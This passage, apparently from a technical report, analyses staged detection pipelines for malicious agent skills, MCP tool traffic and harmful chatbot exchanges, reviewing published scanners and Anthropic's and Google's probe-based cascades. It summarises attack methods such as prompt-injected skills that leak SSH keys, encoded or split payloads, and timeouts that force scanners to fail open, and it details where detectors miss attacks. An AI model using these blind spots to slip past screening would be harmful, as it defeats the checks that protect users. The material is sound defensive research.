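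The network's 97.5% may overstate how well it would do on new attacks, because its training data appear to mix all nine of the study's collections, including these five. That overlap wouldn't change how many attacks the earlier phases cleared.

### When a designer may multiply the rates

The recall of 81% comes from multiplying 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95. Each rate describes a detector's performance on all malicious packages, so multiplying them is correct only if the detectors miss packages independently. Recall is 90% if the misses overlap as much as possible and 80% if they never overlap.

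Viola and Jones avoid the assumption. They also multiply, but they measure each stage's rate on the windows that actually reach it:

P(all three flag) = P(1 flags) × P(2 flags, given that 1 did) × P(3 flags, given that 1 and 2 did)

The recall of two phases together is the first phase's recall times the second phase's recall on the packages that reach it. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the errors overlap. Suppose the registry's classifier would miss 100 of 1,000 malicious packages, including all 50 that the pattern check misses. The classifier then catches 900 of the 950 that reach it, or 94.7%, and the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.947, or 90%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.90, the classifier's recall on all 1,000 packages, would give 85.5%, which is too low.

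The difference also affects false alarms. Viola and Jones found that the non-faces surviving the early stages were harder to reject than typical ones, so later stages had higher false-positive rates at the same detection rate. In the earlier example of overlapping false alarms, where 1,980 harmless packages get both flags instead of 198, the pipeline's work per package would double to about 17 units.

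Even if the detectors are conditionally independent, a designer estimating how many packages will reach the judge has to treat malicious and harmless packages separately, or use rates measured on the packages that reach each phase. The pattern check flags 10.85% of all packages and the classifier 2.88%. Multiplying those shares gives an estimate of 312 packages, but 1,053 reach the judge, because good detectors tend to flag the same malicious packages.

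Counting escalated packages is enough to measure those shares in a running pipeline. Recall is much harder to measure, because the threats that matter most are the ones a phase has cleared. The registry could send the judge a random 1% of the packages that the pattern check clears, but this audit would increase total spending by about half and include an average of only 0.5 malicious packages. Testing the early phases on a collection of known threats costs much less, but it can't measure recall on kinds of threat missing from the collection.

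### Changing the rule that stops a package

All-must-fire is only one way to use the three verdicts. With the same detectors and independent errors, other rules give very different results:

| Rule | Malicious packages stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless packages stopped, of 99,000 | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 950 | 990 | 500 |
| All must fire | 812 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Any two of three | 988 | 313 | 79 |
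| Any fires | 999.75 | 12,555 | 455 |

The any-fires rule misses almost no threats, but it stops 12.7% of the harmless packages and saves little money. A package skips the judge only if an earlier phase blocks it, so the 87,323 packages that pass both earlier phases still go to the judge. The all-must-fire rule saves a lot of money by clearing packages early, which is also how it lets threats through.

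The two-of-three rule runs the pattern check and the classifier on every package and uses their result if they agree. If they disagree, which happens for about 12% of packages, the judge decides. On paper, this is better than using the judge alone on recall, false alarms and cost.

In practice, the gain from voting may be much smaller. Viola and Jones trained three similar face detectors and took the majority vote. At a threshold that allowed ten false detections over the whole test set, voting raised the detection rate from 76.1% to 81.1%. With 78 false detections, it raised the rate only from 92.1% to 93.1%, and with 167 it made no real difference. They attributed the modest improvement to correlated errors.

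### Two thresholds for one phase

A phase that returns a score can use two thresholds, clearing everything below the lower one, blocking everything above the upper one, and escalating everything in between. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each request using the activations of Gemini, Google's language model, and a separately prompted language model judges the requests that score between the two thresholds.

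To see the effect of the band's width, suppose the registry drops the pattern check and starts with the trained classifier. Its scores are spread as follows, in line with its recall of 90% and false-alarm rate of 2% at a threshold of 0.5:

| Classifier's score | Harmless packages | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 88,000 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7,000 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3,200 | 80 |
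| 0.6 to 0.8 | 700 | 160 |
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 700 |

If the judge's error rates are the same for every range of scores, widening the band gives these results:

| Scores that go to the judge | Share escalated | Malicious packages stopped | Harmless packages stopped | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 900 | 1,980 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.3% | 936 | 832 | 36 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 11.2% | 966 | 209 | 76 |
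| All | 100% | 950 | 990 | 520 |

Sending a wider band of scores to the judge costs more, but at first it raises recall and reduces false alarms. Beyond some width, the results get worse as the cost keeps rising. If every package goes to the judge, it catches 19 of the 20 malicious packages with the lowest scores but misses 35 of the 700 that the classifier would have blocked correctly.

Kramár and colleagues saw the same pattern. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than the probe or the model alone, and sending more than the best share raised the error rate again. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive.

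The band doesn't have to be symmetric around 0.5. GuardChain escalates every score within 0.15 of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues call such symmetric bands simple but suboptimal, and choose the two thresholds separately. Their error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, because attacks are very rare among real requests.

With calibrated scores, a designer can calculate both thresholds. Let p be the probability that a package is malicious. Suppose a miss costs the registry 100,000 units, a wrongly blocked package costs 20,000, and the judge has its usual cost and error rates. The expected losses are:

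- Clear: 100,000p
- Block: 20,000(1 − p)
- Escalate: 500 + 0.05 × 100,000p + 0.01 × 20,000(1 − p)

Clearing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.7%, and blocking does when p is above 78%. The registry should escalate everything between the two. The lower threshold is close to zero because a miss causes a much larger loss than running the judge.

A fixed band can also perform badly when a detector's scores aren't centred on 0.5. For toxic language, the best threshold for GuardChain's classifier was 0.15, and the standard band escalated 99.5% of inputs, so the early phases saved almost nothing.

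Widening the band recovers only the threats near its edges. When Majhi and colleagues increased the margin on each side from 0.05 to 0.15, F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.57 on the unfamiliar attacks. That is still far below the 0.98 of the neural network alone. On familiar attacks, F1 stayed at about 0.91, so a designer who tests only on those would see no reason to widen the band.

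### Which phase should run first?

The detector that uses the least compute should usually, but not always, run first. Suppose detector A uses 1 unit of compute and settles 30% of inputs, while detector B uses 2 units and settles 90%. Running A first uses an average of 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4 units per input. Running B first uses 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 units, so B should run first.

The general rule comes from swapping two neighbouring phases. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) makes this comparison for a search in which each test checks one possible answer and the search ends at the correct one. For phases k and j, let c be the cost and q the share of inputs that a phase settles:

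- k before j costs c_k + (1 − q_k)c_j
- j before k costs c_j + (1 − q_j)c_k

Running k first costs less when q_j c_k < q_k c_j, or equivalently c_k/q_k < c_j/q_j. The swap doesn't affect earlier phases. It doesn't affect later ones either, because the same share of inputs gets past both k and j in either order. Repeating the comparison for every neighbouring pair puts the phases in order of cost divided by the share they settle, lowest first.

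*Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, gives this order as optimal when a single negative result decides the outcome, as in all-must-fire, or when a single positive result does, as in any-fires. In each case, q is the probability of the deciding result. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists other names for the problem, including pipelined filter ordering and satisficing search.

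In the registry under all-must-fire, the pattern check settles 89% of packages by clearing them, so its ratio is 1.1. The ratios are 21 for the classifier and 510 for the judge, so the order from least to most expensive is right. The costs differ so much that almost no realistic change in the shares settled would change that order. The rule is more useful for choosing between phases with similar costs, such as two pattern checks.

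The derivation assumes that each phase settles the same share of inputs wherever it comes in the order. This isn't quite true even in the registry, where the classifier clears 97% of all packages but only 90% of those that the pattern check has flagged, because a larger share of flagged packages is malicious. When the better order isn't obvious, a designer should measure the cost of both on real traffic.

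The shares may also be uncertain or change over time. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) assumes that a designer knows only a range for each test's probability of passing, and looks for the order with the lowest worst-case cost. For any order, the expected cost is linear in each probability separately, so the worst case occurs when each probability is at either the top or the bottom of its range. In *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters*, Babu, Motwani and colleagues (2004) instead reorder filters while they run, as the data and the filters' behaviour change.

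None of these methods can show whether a phase belongs in the pipeline. The ordering rule counts every settled input, even if the phase settled it wrongly. A detector that takes 1 unit of work and clears everything has an excellent ratio of 1 but catches nothing. Under all-must-fire, reordering the same detectors changes only the amount of work, because a package still needs a flag from all of them.

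### What happens when a phase gives no verdict?

A phase can crash, time out or return an answer that the next program can't read. For example, an LLM judge may refuse to answer, or write a paragraph where the pipeline expects one word. A phase in GuardChain must return block, allow or escalate, so the builder of such a pipeline must decide which of the three a failure counts as. A phase fails open if the pipeline allows the input after a failure, and fails closed if the pipeline blocks it.

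Whether a phase should fail open or fail closed depends on its position in the sequence. If the registry's judge times out on 2% of the packages it receives, or about 21 packages, failing open lets through about 16 malicious packages that the judge would have caught. Failing closed blocks only about 4 harmless ones, because 81% of the packages that reach the judge are malicious.

The pattern check receives mostly harmless packages, so failing closed would mostly block harmless ones. If it times out on 2% of packages, failing closed blocks 1,980 harmless packages and failing open clears 20 malicious ones. Escalating all 2,000 to the classifier is better, and adds only about half a unit to the average compute per package. An early phase can usually pass the inputs it fails on to the next phase, but the last phase has to fail open, fail closed or send the input to a person.

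These figures treat failures as random, but an attacker may be able to cause them. A very large file or a deeply nested archive can exhaust a scanner's time limit. If the phase fails open, the attacker can get a package through by slowing the scanner, without having to fool it. If it fails closed, overloading the judge can also block other people's harmless packages. The phases limit that damage because only about 1% of packages normally need the judge. If it had to read every package, an outage would stop the whole registry.

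A verdict of "review" causes a similar problem. If the software stops a package only when the verdict is "block", then "review" has the same effect as clearing it. If the software holds the package for a person, that person becomes another phase, which costs money and has limited capacity. A team that can read 200 packages a day but receives 300 falls behind by 100 every day. The registry then has to decide whether to make waiting packages available to users, which is again a choice between failing open and failing closed. A registry may be able to hold a package for a day, but a chatbot can't keep a user waiting that long.

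Failures can also distort a detector's measured recall. If 2% of the judge's calls time out and the phase fails open, its real recall is about 93%, but it still appears to be 95% when testers exclude time-outs from the results. The real recall is even lower if malicious packages time out more often than harmless ones.

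## How much do static and pattern phases settle in scanners for agent skills and tools?

Real scanners for AI agent add-ons closely resemble the invented registry. Public collections hold tens of thousands of these add-ons, and the scanners typically run static checks before any language model. Several research groups have published the share of packages that the static phase settles, but figures for the share of threats it wrongly clears are harder to find.

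### Why skills and tool servers need scanning

An agent skill's instructions are usually in a file named SKILL.md, which sometimes comes with scripts. An agent loads the skill when a task needs it, then acts on it with access to the user's files, passwords and network. A skill can appear on ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw, without human review.

A tool server gives an agent functions to call, such as a database search. Many servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a model discover third-party tools while it works. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which classifies attacks on MCP and defences against them, points out that attackers can therefore act through the supply chain and through material the model reads before it calls any tool. It finds that most existing defences focus on the tools themselves and leave gaps elsewhere, such as in the program that coordinates the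 tools.

Malicious skills are rare. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills by observing their behaviour, and a count of at least 1,184 that have appeared on ClawHub. Some attacks contain no suspicious code. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarize the user's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers, and include the summary in its answer.

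### SkillSieve, phase by phase

Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, describe a three-phase scanner for ClawHub. The first phase makes no model calls. It combines four static modules:

- About 60 pattern rules match text typical of credential theft, hidden payloads, prompt injection and similar attacks.
- A parser counts operations in the scripts, such as network calls and system commands.
- A metadata check compares the skill's name with the 100 most popular names, to find imitations, and flags requests for sensitive settings.
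- A text check counts links, mentions of sensitive files and urgent words such as "immediately".

A weighted formula turns these signals into a score between 0 and 1. The phase clears every skill that scores below 0.3 and escalates the rest without blocking any.

In the second phase, a language model handles four sub-tasks in parallel. It judges whether the instructions match the skill's stated purpose, whether the skill needs the permissions it requests, whether the instructions conceal anything, and whether the scripts agree with SKILL.md. The four scores have weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15, and the phase clears a skill if the weighted sum is below 0.4, so no single sub-task can escalate a skill. A script that completely contradicts SKILL.md adds only 0.15 to the sum. Hou and Yang suggest escalating on the highest score instead, but for a different reason. About a third of this phase's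 false alarms came from cryptocurrency skills, which handle private keys as part of their normal work.

The third phase is a jury of three models from different developers. A unanimous verdict is final. If the models disagree, each reads the others' evidence and votes again. In this second vote, at least two votes for "malicious" block the skill, and one holds it for a person to review.

Hou and Yang tested the pipeline on 390 skills with human-reviewed labels, of which 55 were malicious:

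| Phases run | Malicious skills flagged, of 55 | Harmless skills flagged, of 335 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static only | 55 | 106 | 34% |
| Static and sub-tasks | 55 | 28 | 66% |
| All three | 52 | 5 | 91% |

The jury removed 23 of the 28 remaining false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills that both earlier phases had flagged. It held four skills for human review, which these counts treat as flagged. One of the four was malicious, and a simple majority vote would have cleared it.

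ClawHub had 49,592 skills in April 2026. The static phase scanned them all in 31 minutes on a $440 single-board computer, cleared 86%, and escalated the other 6,871 to model review. Hou and Yang estimate that scanning the whole registry this way costs $297, against $496 for a single model call per skill. The saving is 40% rather than 86% because each escalated skill needs several model calls, which together cost about four cents.

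The static phase's perfect recall is weaker evidence than it looks. Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 to lie below 0.35, the lowest score of any malicious skill in the test set, so it was bound to catch all 55. Even if they had chosen the threshold beforehand, catching 55 out of 55 would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%. Nearly all of the 42,721 skills that the phase cleared on ClawHub have no human label, so it is unknown how many of them are malicious.

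The final 91% precision also depends on the test set, in which 14% of the skills were malicious. If only 157 in 98,380 were malicious, about 9% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The real figure could be higher, because the harmless skills in the test set seem unusually suspicious. The static phase flagged 32% of them, compared with 14% of all skills on ClawHub.

Hou and Yang also generated 100 skills that hide credential theft with five evasion techniques, such as encoding it, splitting it across files or delaying it. SkillSieve caught all 100, but Hou and Yang built both the scanner and the samples, and the rules that caught the delayed and conditional attacks are named after those techniques. In the static phase, their encoded example scored 0.35 and their split example 0.40, so a slightly better disguise might have scored below the threshold.

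### What the model phase loses

Liu and colleagues used a similar design to survey 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. A skill became a candidate if either a static scanner or LLM-Guard, an open-source collection of small classifiers, flagged it. This step cleared 59% of the skills and left 12,847 candidates. For 90% of these, only the static scanner had raised a flag. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed the candidates, the pipeline flagged 26.1% of all skills.

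Liu and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, which include careless habits such as not specifying which version of a software library to use, so their figure is not the share of malicious skills. They classified 5.2% of the skills as having patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent.

To check the pipeline, two researchers labelled 200 real skills by hand without seeing its verdicts, and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The static rules alone had a recall of 91.2%, and 71.4% of their flags were correct. The full pipeline had a recall of 82.5%, and 86.7% of its flags were correct. The language model's review therefore removed about 15 false alarms but lost five or six vulnerable skills. These are the builders' own figures, but they are more convincing than most because the builders finalized the rules before collecting the test skills.

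Liu and colleagues limited the loss with unequal thresholds. The model needed a confidence of 0.6 to confirm a finding but 0.8 to overturn a static finding, which cut the misses caused by the model 23%. The remaining misses included skills that assemble a web address from fragments, describe a harmful action in innocent words, or act only under certain conditions.

### Settling most skills can still mean clearing the dangerous ones

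SkillsMetric, the five-stage static scanner whose score formula appeared earlier, would settle an even larger share than SkillSieve if a language model reviewed only the skills it flags. It flags 1.75% of the 138,133 real skills mentioned earlier, so the static phase would settle more than 98% of them, in about 16 minutes at 142 skills a second. But when Chen and colleagues ran it on their 266 synthetic malicious skills, it flagged only 62%, so about 100 would never have reached the model.

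The result depends heavily on the kind of attack:

| Attack | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out (data exfiltration) | 28 | 93% |
| Payload concealed in other data | 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 45% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Script fetched from elsewhere | 29 | 28% |
| Deleting or damaging the user's files (host destruction) | 11 | 0% |

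Static checks do well when an attack leaves traces in the structure of the code, as data exfiltration does. Deleting a user's projects is harder for them to detect because it needs only a command that harmless clean-up scripts also contain. Prompt injection may involve no code at all, and the five injections that SkillsMetric caught contained code blocks.

Some of these groups are very small. With 12 samples, a measured rate of 42% is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 68%. Chen and colleagues made most of the malicious skills by inserting attacks into real, harmless ones, and they acknowledge that a determined attacker would disguise an attack better.

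These misses barely affect the share of skills that a phase settles, because nearly all skills are harmless. If 1% of skills are malicious and two phases treat harmless skills alike, a phase that clears every malicious skill settles only one percentage point more of the total than a phase that escalates them all. A designer therefore needs to know the phase's recall for each kind of attack as well as the share it settles.

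The 1.75% also needs a caveat, because SkillsMetric read only the SKILL.md files in the large scan, and malicious code usually sits in the accompanying scripts. When Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills by hand, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system).

### Blocking outright or only escalating

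A false alarm in SkillSieve's static phase costs about four cents, but it would keep a harmless skill from its users if the phase could block. When Hou and Yang moved the scanner to 52 packages for Feishu, an office platform, the static phase flagged 14 of them and the second phase cleared 13 of those. A rule for delayed attacks had matched timestamps in ordinary documentation. A rule for prompt injection had matched an email skill's instructions for resisting prompt injection, which quoted a typical attack.

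Gao and colleagues tested two scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and Nvidia's SkillSpector. In both, the static stage blocks what it flags and escalates the rest to a model stage, which makes the final decision. The test used 60 pairs of skills from public collections, each with a malicious skill and a harmless counterpart. In half of the pairs, the two versions typically differ by one line. In the table, the miss rate is what they call the overlook rate, and the false-alarm rate is what they call the overkill rate.

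| Scanner | Stages run | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Static only | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Cisco | Static and model | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| SkillSpector | Static only | 46.7% | 45.0% |
| SkillSpector | Static and model | 1.7% | 53.3% |

Cisco's model stage caught 29 of the 40 malicious skills that the static stage had missed, and wrongly blocked only one more harmless skill. SkillSpector's model stage caught 27 of 28 and wrongly blocked five more. Cisco's static stage had already blocked 11 harmless skills and SkillSpector's had blocked 27, and no later stage could release them. Most of both scanners' false alarms therefore come from the static stage.

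If the same static stages could only clear or escalate skills, as in SkillSieve, the model could release harmless skills that they had flagged, and false-alarm rates could fall below 18.3% and 45.0%. But the stages would clear the 40 and 28 malicious skills that they don't flag, so the miss rates could not fall below 66.7% and 46.7%. These stages miss too many malicious skills to be used for clearing, and SkillSpector's in particular raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking. Escalating every skill to the model would avoid both problems but lose the saving.

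Even with both stages, Cisco's scanner missed four of the eight skills that delete or alter files and all three that switch off safeguards, though it caught every exfiltration attack. SkillsMetric has a similar weakness. The estimates are rough because they come from only 60 pairs, and Cisco's overall miss rate of 18.3% has a 95% interval from 10.6% to 29.9%. Gao and colleagues also used the two scanners as baselines for their own competing product, a gate that checks what a skill sends over the network while it runs.

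Like the any-fires rule in the registry, a static phase that can only block saves little work. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a filter for traffic between models and tool servers. The filter runs seven kinds of pattern check first, followed by a small trained classifier and an LLM judge. The pattern checks take 1.79 milliseconds on average, and the pipeline halts if they find a serious problem.

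Xing and colleagues report that the pattern checks caught 38.9% of attacks and that 97.7% of their flags were correct. These figures correspond to flagging 168 of 432 attacks and 4 of 621 harmless inputs. If every flag halts the pipeline, the checks settle 16% of the test inputs. On ordinary traffic, which is almost all harmless, they would settle less than 1% and pass nearly all the rest to the slower classifier, which takes 55 milliseconds. The full pipeline averaged 456 milliseconds across eight judges, ranging from 91 milliseconds to almost two seconds.

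The pattern checks add little to detection either. The classifier alone caught 404 of the 432 attacks with 14 false alarms, and adding the pattern checks brought this to 406 with 17 false alarms. The builders reported all of these numbers themselves, and the test attacks are largely synthetic. GPT-4 wrote many of them, and others came from public lists of malicious commands. The classifier was also trained on other samples from the same collection, which probably improves its results on this test.

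Blocking early can still be worthwhile if the detector is precise enough. Hou and Yang tried adding a trained classifier after SkillSieve's static phase and let it block any skill it gave at least a 0.98 probability of being malicious. On the test set, this reduced the number of skills sent to the language models from 161 to 109. Recall did not change, and false alarms rose from five to seven. The reduction would be smaller in a registry with a lower share of malicious skills, because the classifier settles only skills that look malicious. Hou and Yang decided against letting it clear skills as well, because every threshold they tried missed malicious skills by authors absent from the training data.

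A phase can also vary its response by finding. According to core0-io, Nio's pattern check blocks a web request that contains a private encryption key, but asks the user to confirm one that contains an access token for a service such as GitHub. Agents have ordinary reasons to send such a token, whereas a private key should hardly ever leave the computer. The documentation doesn't include detection rates for either rule.

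### Static findings as evidence for a model

A static phase doesn't have to settle any skills. In the pipeline from *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a group of language models decides on each skill, using the static findings and a record of what the skill did in a sandbox. An AI agent produces this record by trying out the skill for up to five minutes, skipping dangerous steps and noting what it skipped.

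The test set had 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that played no part in the development. Truong-Le and colleagues kept the deciding models the same and varied only the evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious skills flagged, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 54 | 21 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| Files and both | 68 | 5 |

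Static findings alone made the models flag far too few skills. They removed 18 false alarms, but recall fell from 68% to 35%. The models may have treated a short or mild list of findings as a sign that a skill was safe, though the experiment doesn't test this. When the models also had the sandbox record, the static findings added five detections and no new false alarms.

Truong-Le and colleagues also ran existing scanners on the same skills. Cisco's scanner with its optional language model caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, as many as the new pipeline, though not necessarily the same ones. It raised 40 false alarms, and the pipeline raised five. They point out that the comparison can't show that the pipeline's design is responsible. They ran Cisco's scanner with an 8-billion-parameter model, while their pipeline used a 122-billion-parameter model for planning and final verdicts. The evidence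 table is a fairer test because every row uses the same models. But the pipeline's builders ran that test themselves, with a single run per skill, and many of the harmless skills had no independent check.

Without the language model, Cisco's scanner did better on both counts, catching 73 malicious skills and raising 33 false alarms. Its recall was 91%, whereas the static stage in the test by Gao and colleagues caught only 33%. The two tests used different skills, scanner versions and thresholds. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a flag, while Gao and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity. Counting any alert suits a phase that clears or escalates skills, while counting only the more severe findings is closer to what a blocking phase needs.

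Counting alerts can be misleading. YARA, a general tool for matching files against rules, raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious one.

The new pipeline is accurate but slow, because its static phase doesn't reduce the work of the later phases. The language models alone take an average of 156 seconds per skill. At that rate, one such system would need 89 days to process the 49,592 skills that SkillSieve's static phase scanned in 31 minutes, and the sandbox runs would add to that. A registry of this size would have to run many copies in parallel or add a fast first phase to clear some skills, in which case the pipeline would miss any that phase wrongly cleared.

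## How well do staged classifiers around language models work?

A chatbot has far less time for screening than a registry of agent skills. Every conversation has to be classified while the answer is appearing on the user's screen, although almost all conversations are harmless. The threats are also in ordinary language, where pattern checks are weakest. Developers of language models therefore often use a small trained classifier as the first phase.

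### Anthropic's first cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that screen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

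The oldest of the four systems uses one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. Some attacks got past both because the harm was visible only when the prompt and answer were read together. The second system therefore has a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the prompt while Claude is still writing. It uses 50% more compute than the first system because a larger model reads the answers.

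The third system is a cascade. A small exchange classifier reads everything and escalates about 10% of exchanges to a larger one, and only the larger one can block. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, so if the larger one costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

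1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units, or 77% of the total cost. Escalating less would save little, because the cost would still be 0.33 units if nothing were escalated. In the invented registry, by contrast, the first phase costs a five-hundredth as much as the judge.

The cascade also accounts for only part of the headline saving. It uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient large classifier would have cut compute threefold without any cascade. The cascade itself therefore contributes a factor of 1.8, somewhat below the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply.

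### A first phase that is nearly free

The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system protects. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. These are the only extra calculations, because Claude computes the activations anyway.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimate that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

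Training such a probe is harder than running it. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then give the opening a low score without a penalty, but training heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. The researchers also average the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

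On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the large classifier. If the probe is free, the system costs 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The four systems compare as follows:

| System | Relative cost | Share of traffic refused | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 test queries |
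|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 0.0051 |

The table's computation figures are relative to the first system's classifiers, not to the computation needed to run Claude. Anthropic's original 2025 classifiers added 23% to that computation. If the first system in the table adds about as much, the last one adds less than 1%.

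Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 2025 version's 0.38%, but the first cascade refused only 0.036%, or about 14 fewer exchanges in every 100,000 than the final system. This difference may come partly from the traffic, since the final figure is from a month in which the system scored real conversations in the background, and the others are from each system's first week in production.

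In either cascade, fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal.

### Why the probe adds more than a second classifier

In many cascades, the last phase's verdict replaces the earlier ones. Anthropic's final system instead keeps the probe's score and combines it with the large classifier's:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives a probability of 88% and the classifier 12%, their logits are about 2 and −2. The combined logit is 0.2, or a probability of 55%, so the probe counts slightly more when the two disagree.

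Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges by human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The classifiers' training data included no exchanges by these red-teamers. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe alone let fewer attacks through than the small classifier and nearly matched the large one. Combining the probe with the large classifier worked substantially better than either alone. Combining the two classifiers brought only a modest gain and took more compute.

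The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The large classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the small classifier's. Both classifiers are language models that take the same text as input, whereas the probe uses Claude's internal activations. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference in inputs probably matters more than the difference in training.

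The weights in this experiment were chosen using the same 7,000 exchanges used to measure the result, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because each pair had only one weight to choose, equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the large classifier, and the pair of classifiers benefited in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they chose the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for the final system.

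A larger concern is that the red-teamers may have been attacking systems made of separate classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier campaigns. They would then have had reason to look for weaknesses in those classifiers but not in the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, so it depends on the second phase to let them through.

The combination saved less compute on real traffic than the offline test suggested. On the test's 7,000 exchanges, it beat the large classifier while using a hundredth of the compute. Escalating 5.5% of real traffic takes about an eighteenth of the large classifier's compute.

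### How much the attack tests prove

To measure robustness, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a single method that would get Claude to answer eight questions about such weapons. A method counts as a high-risk finding if it gets Claude to answer at least six of the eight with at least half the detail a model without safeguards gives. Language models grade the answers.

The rates in the table suggest that each system was at least as strong as the one before it, but they are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 findings. Testers sent the final system 198,000 queries. That many queries would produce 3.7 findings on average at the first system's rate, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The chance of one or none rises to about half at the first cascade's rate. The single finding is therefore weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the first cascade, though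 it fits the claim that the large saving in compute didn't make the system much weaker.

There is better evidence for reading prompts and answers together. The three systems that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 queries in total, and the system with separate classifiers had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in the same direction less than 5% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent, but one skilled tester may account for several findings, which would make such a gap more likely to occur by chance.

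The campaigns also differed. Before testing the first cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the testers, so the table probably understates the progress since the second system. The four systems also protected different versions of Claude.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal method against either cascade, meaning one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal methods against the first cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. When testers in a bounty programme find no universal method, the result therefore shows only what those testers could do in the time they spent. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final system.

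The findings also measure each system as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the share of attacks that the probe escalates, which sets the upper limit on the final system's recall. Some of the holes they found during development were bugs in the surrounding software that could let attacks through, and they conclude that reliable infrastructure is itself a security requirement.

### Google's probe and its blind spots

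Google's cascade for detecting requests for cyberattacks also starts with a probe, but this probe reads one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of every layer, and only the prompt instead of the whole exchange.

Kramár and colleagues found that simple probes fail on very long prompts, some of them close to a million tokens. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in such prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average. The probe they selected takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed only 3%.

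Looking for a peak score can cause false positives, because a longer harmless prompt has more chances to produce one. One variant, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every request. On the weighted error measure described earlier, it scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash. These similar averages hide large differences:

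| Type of input | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
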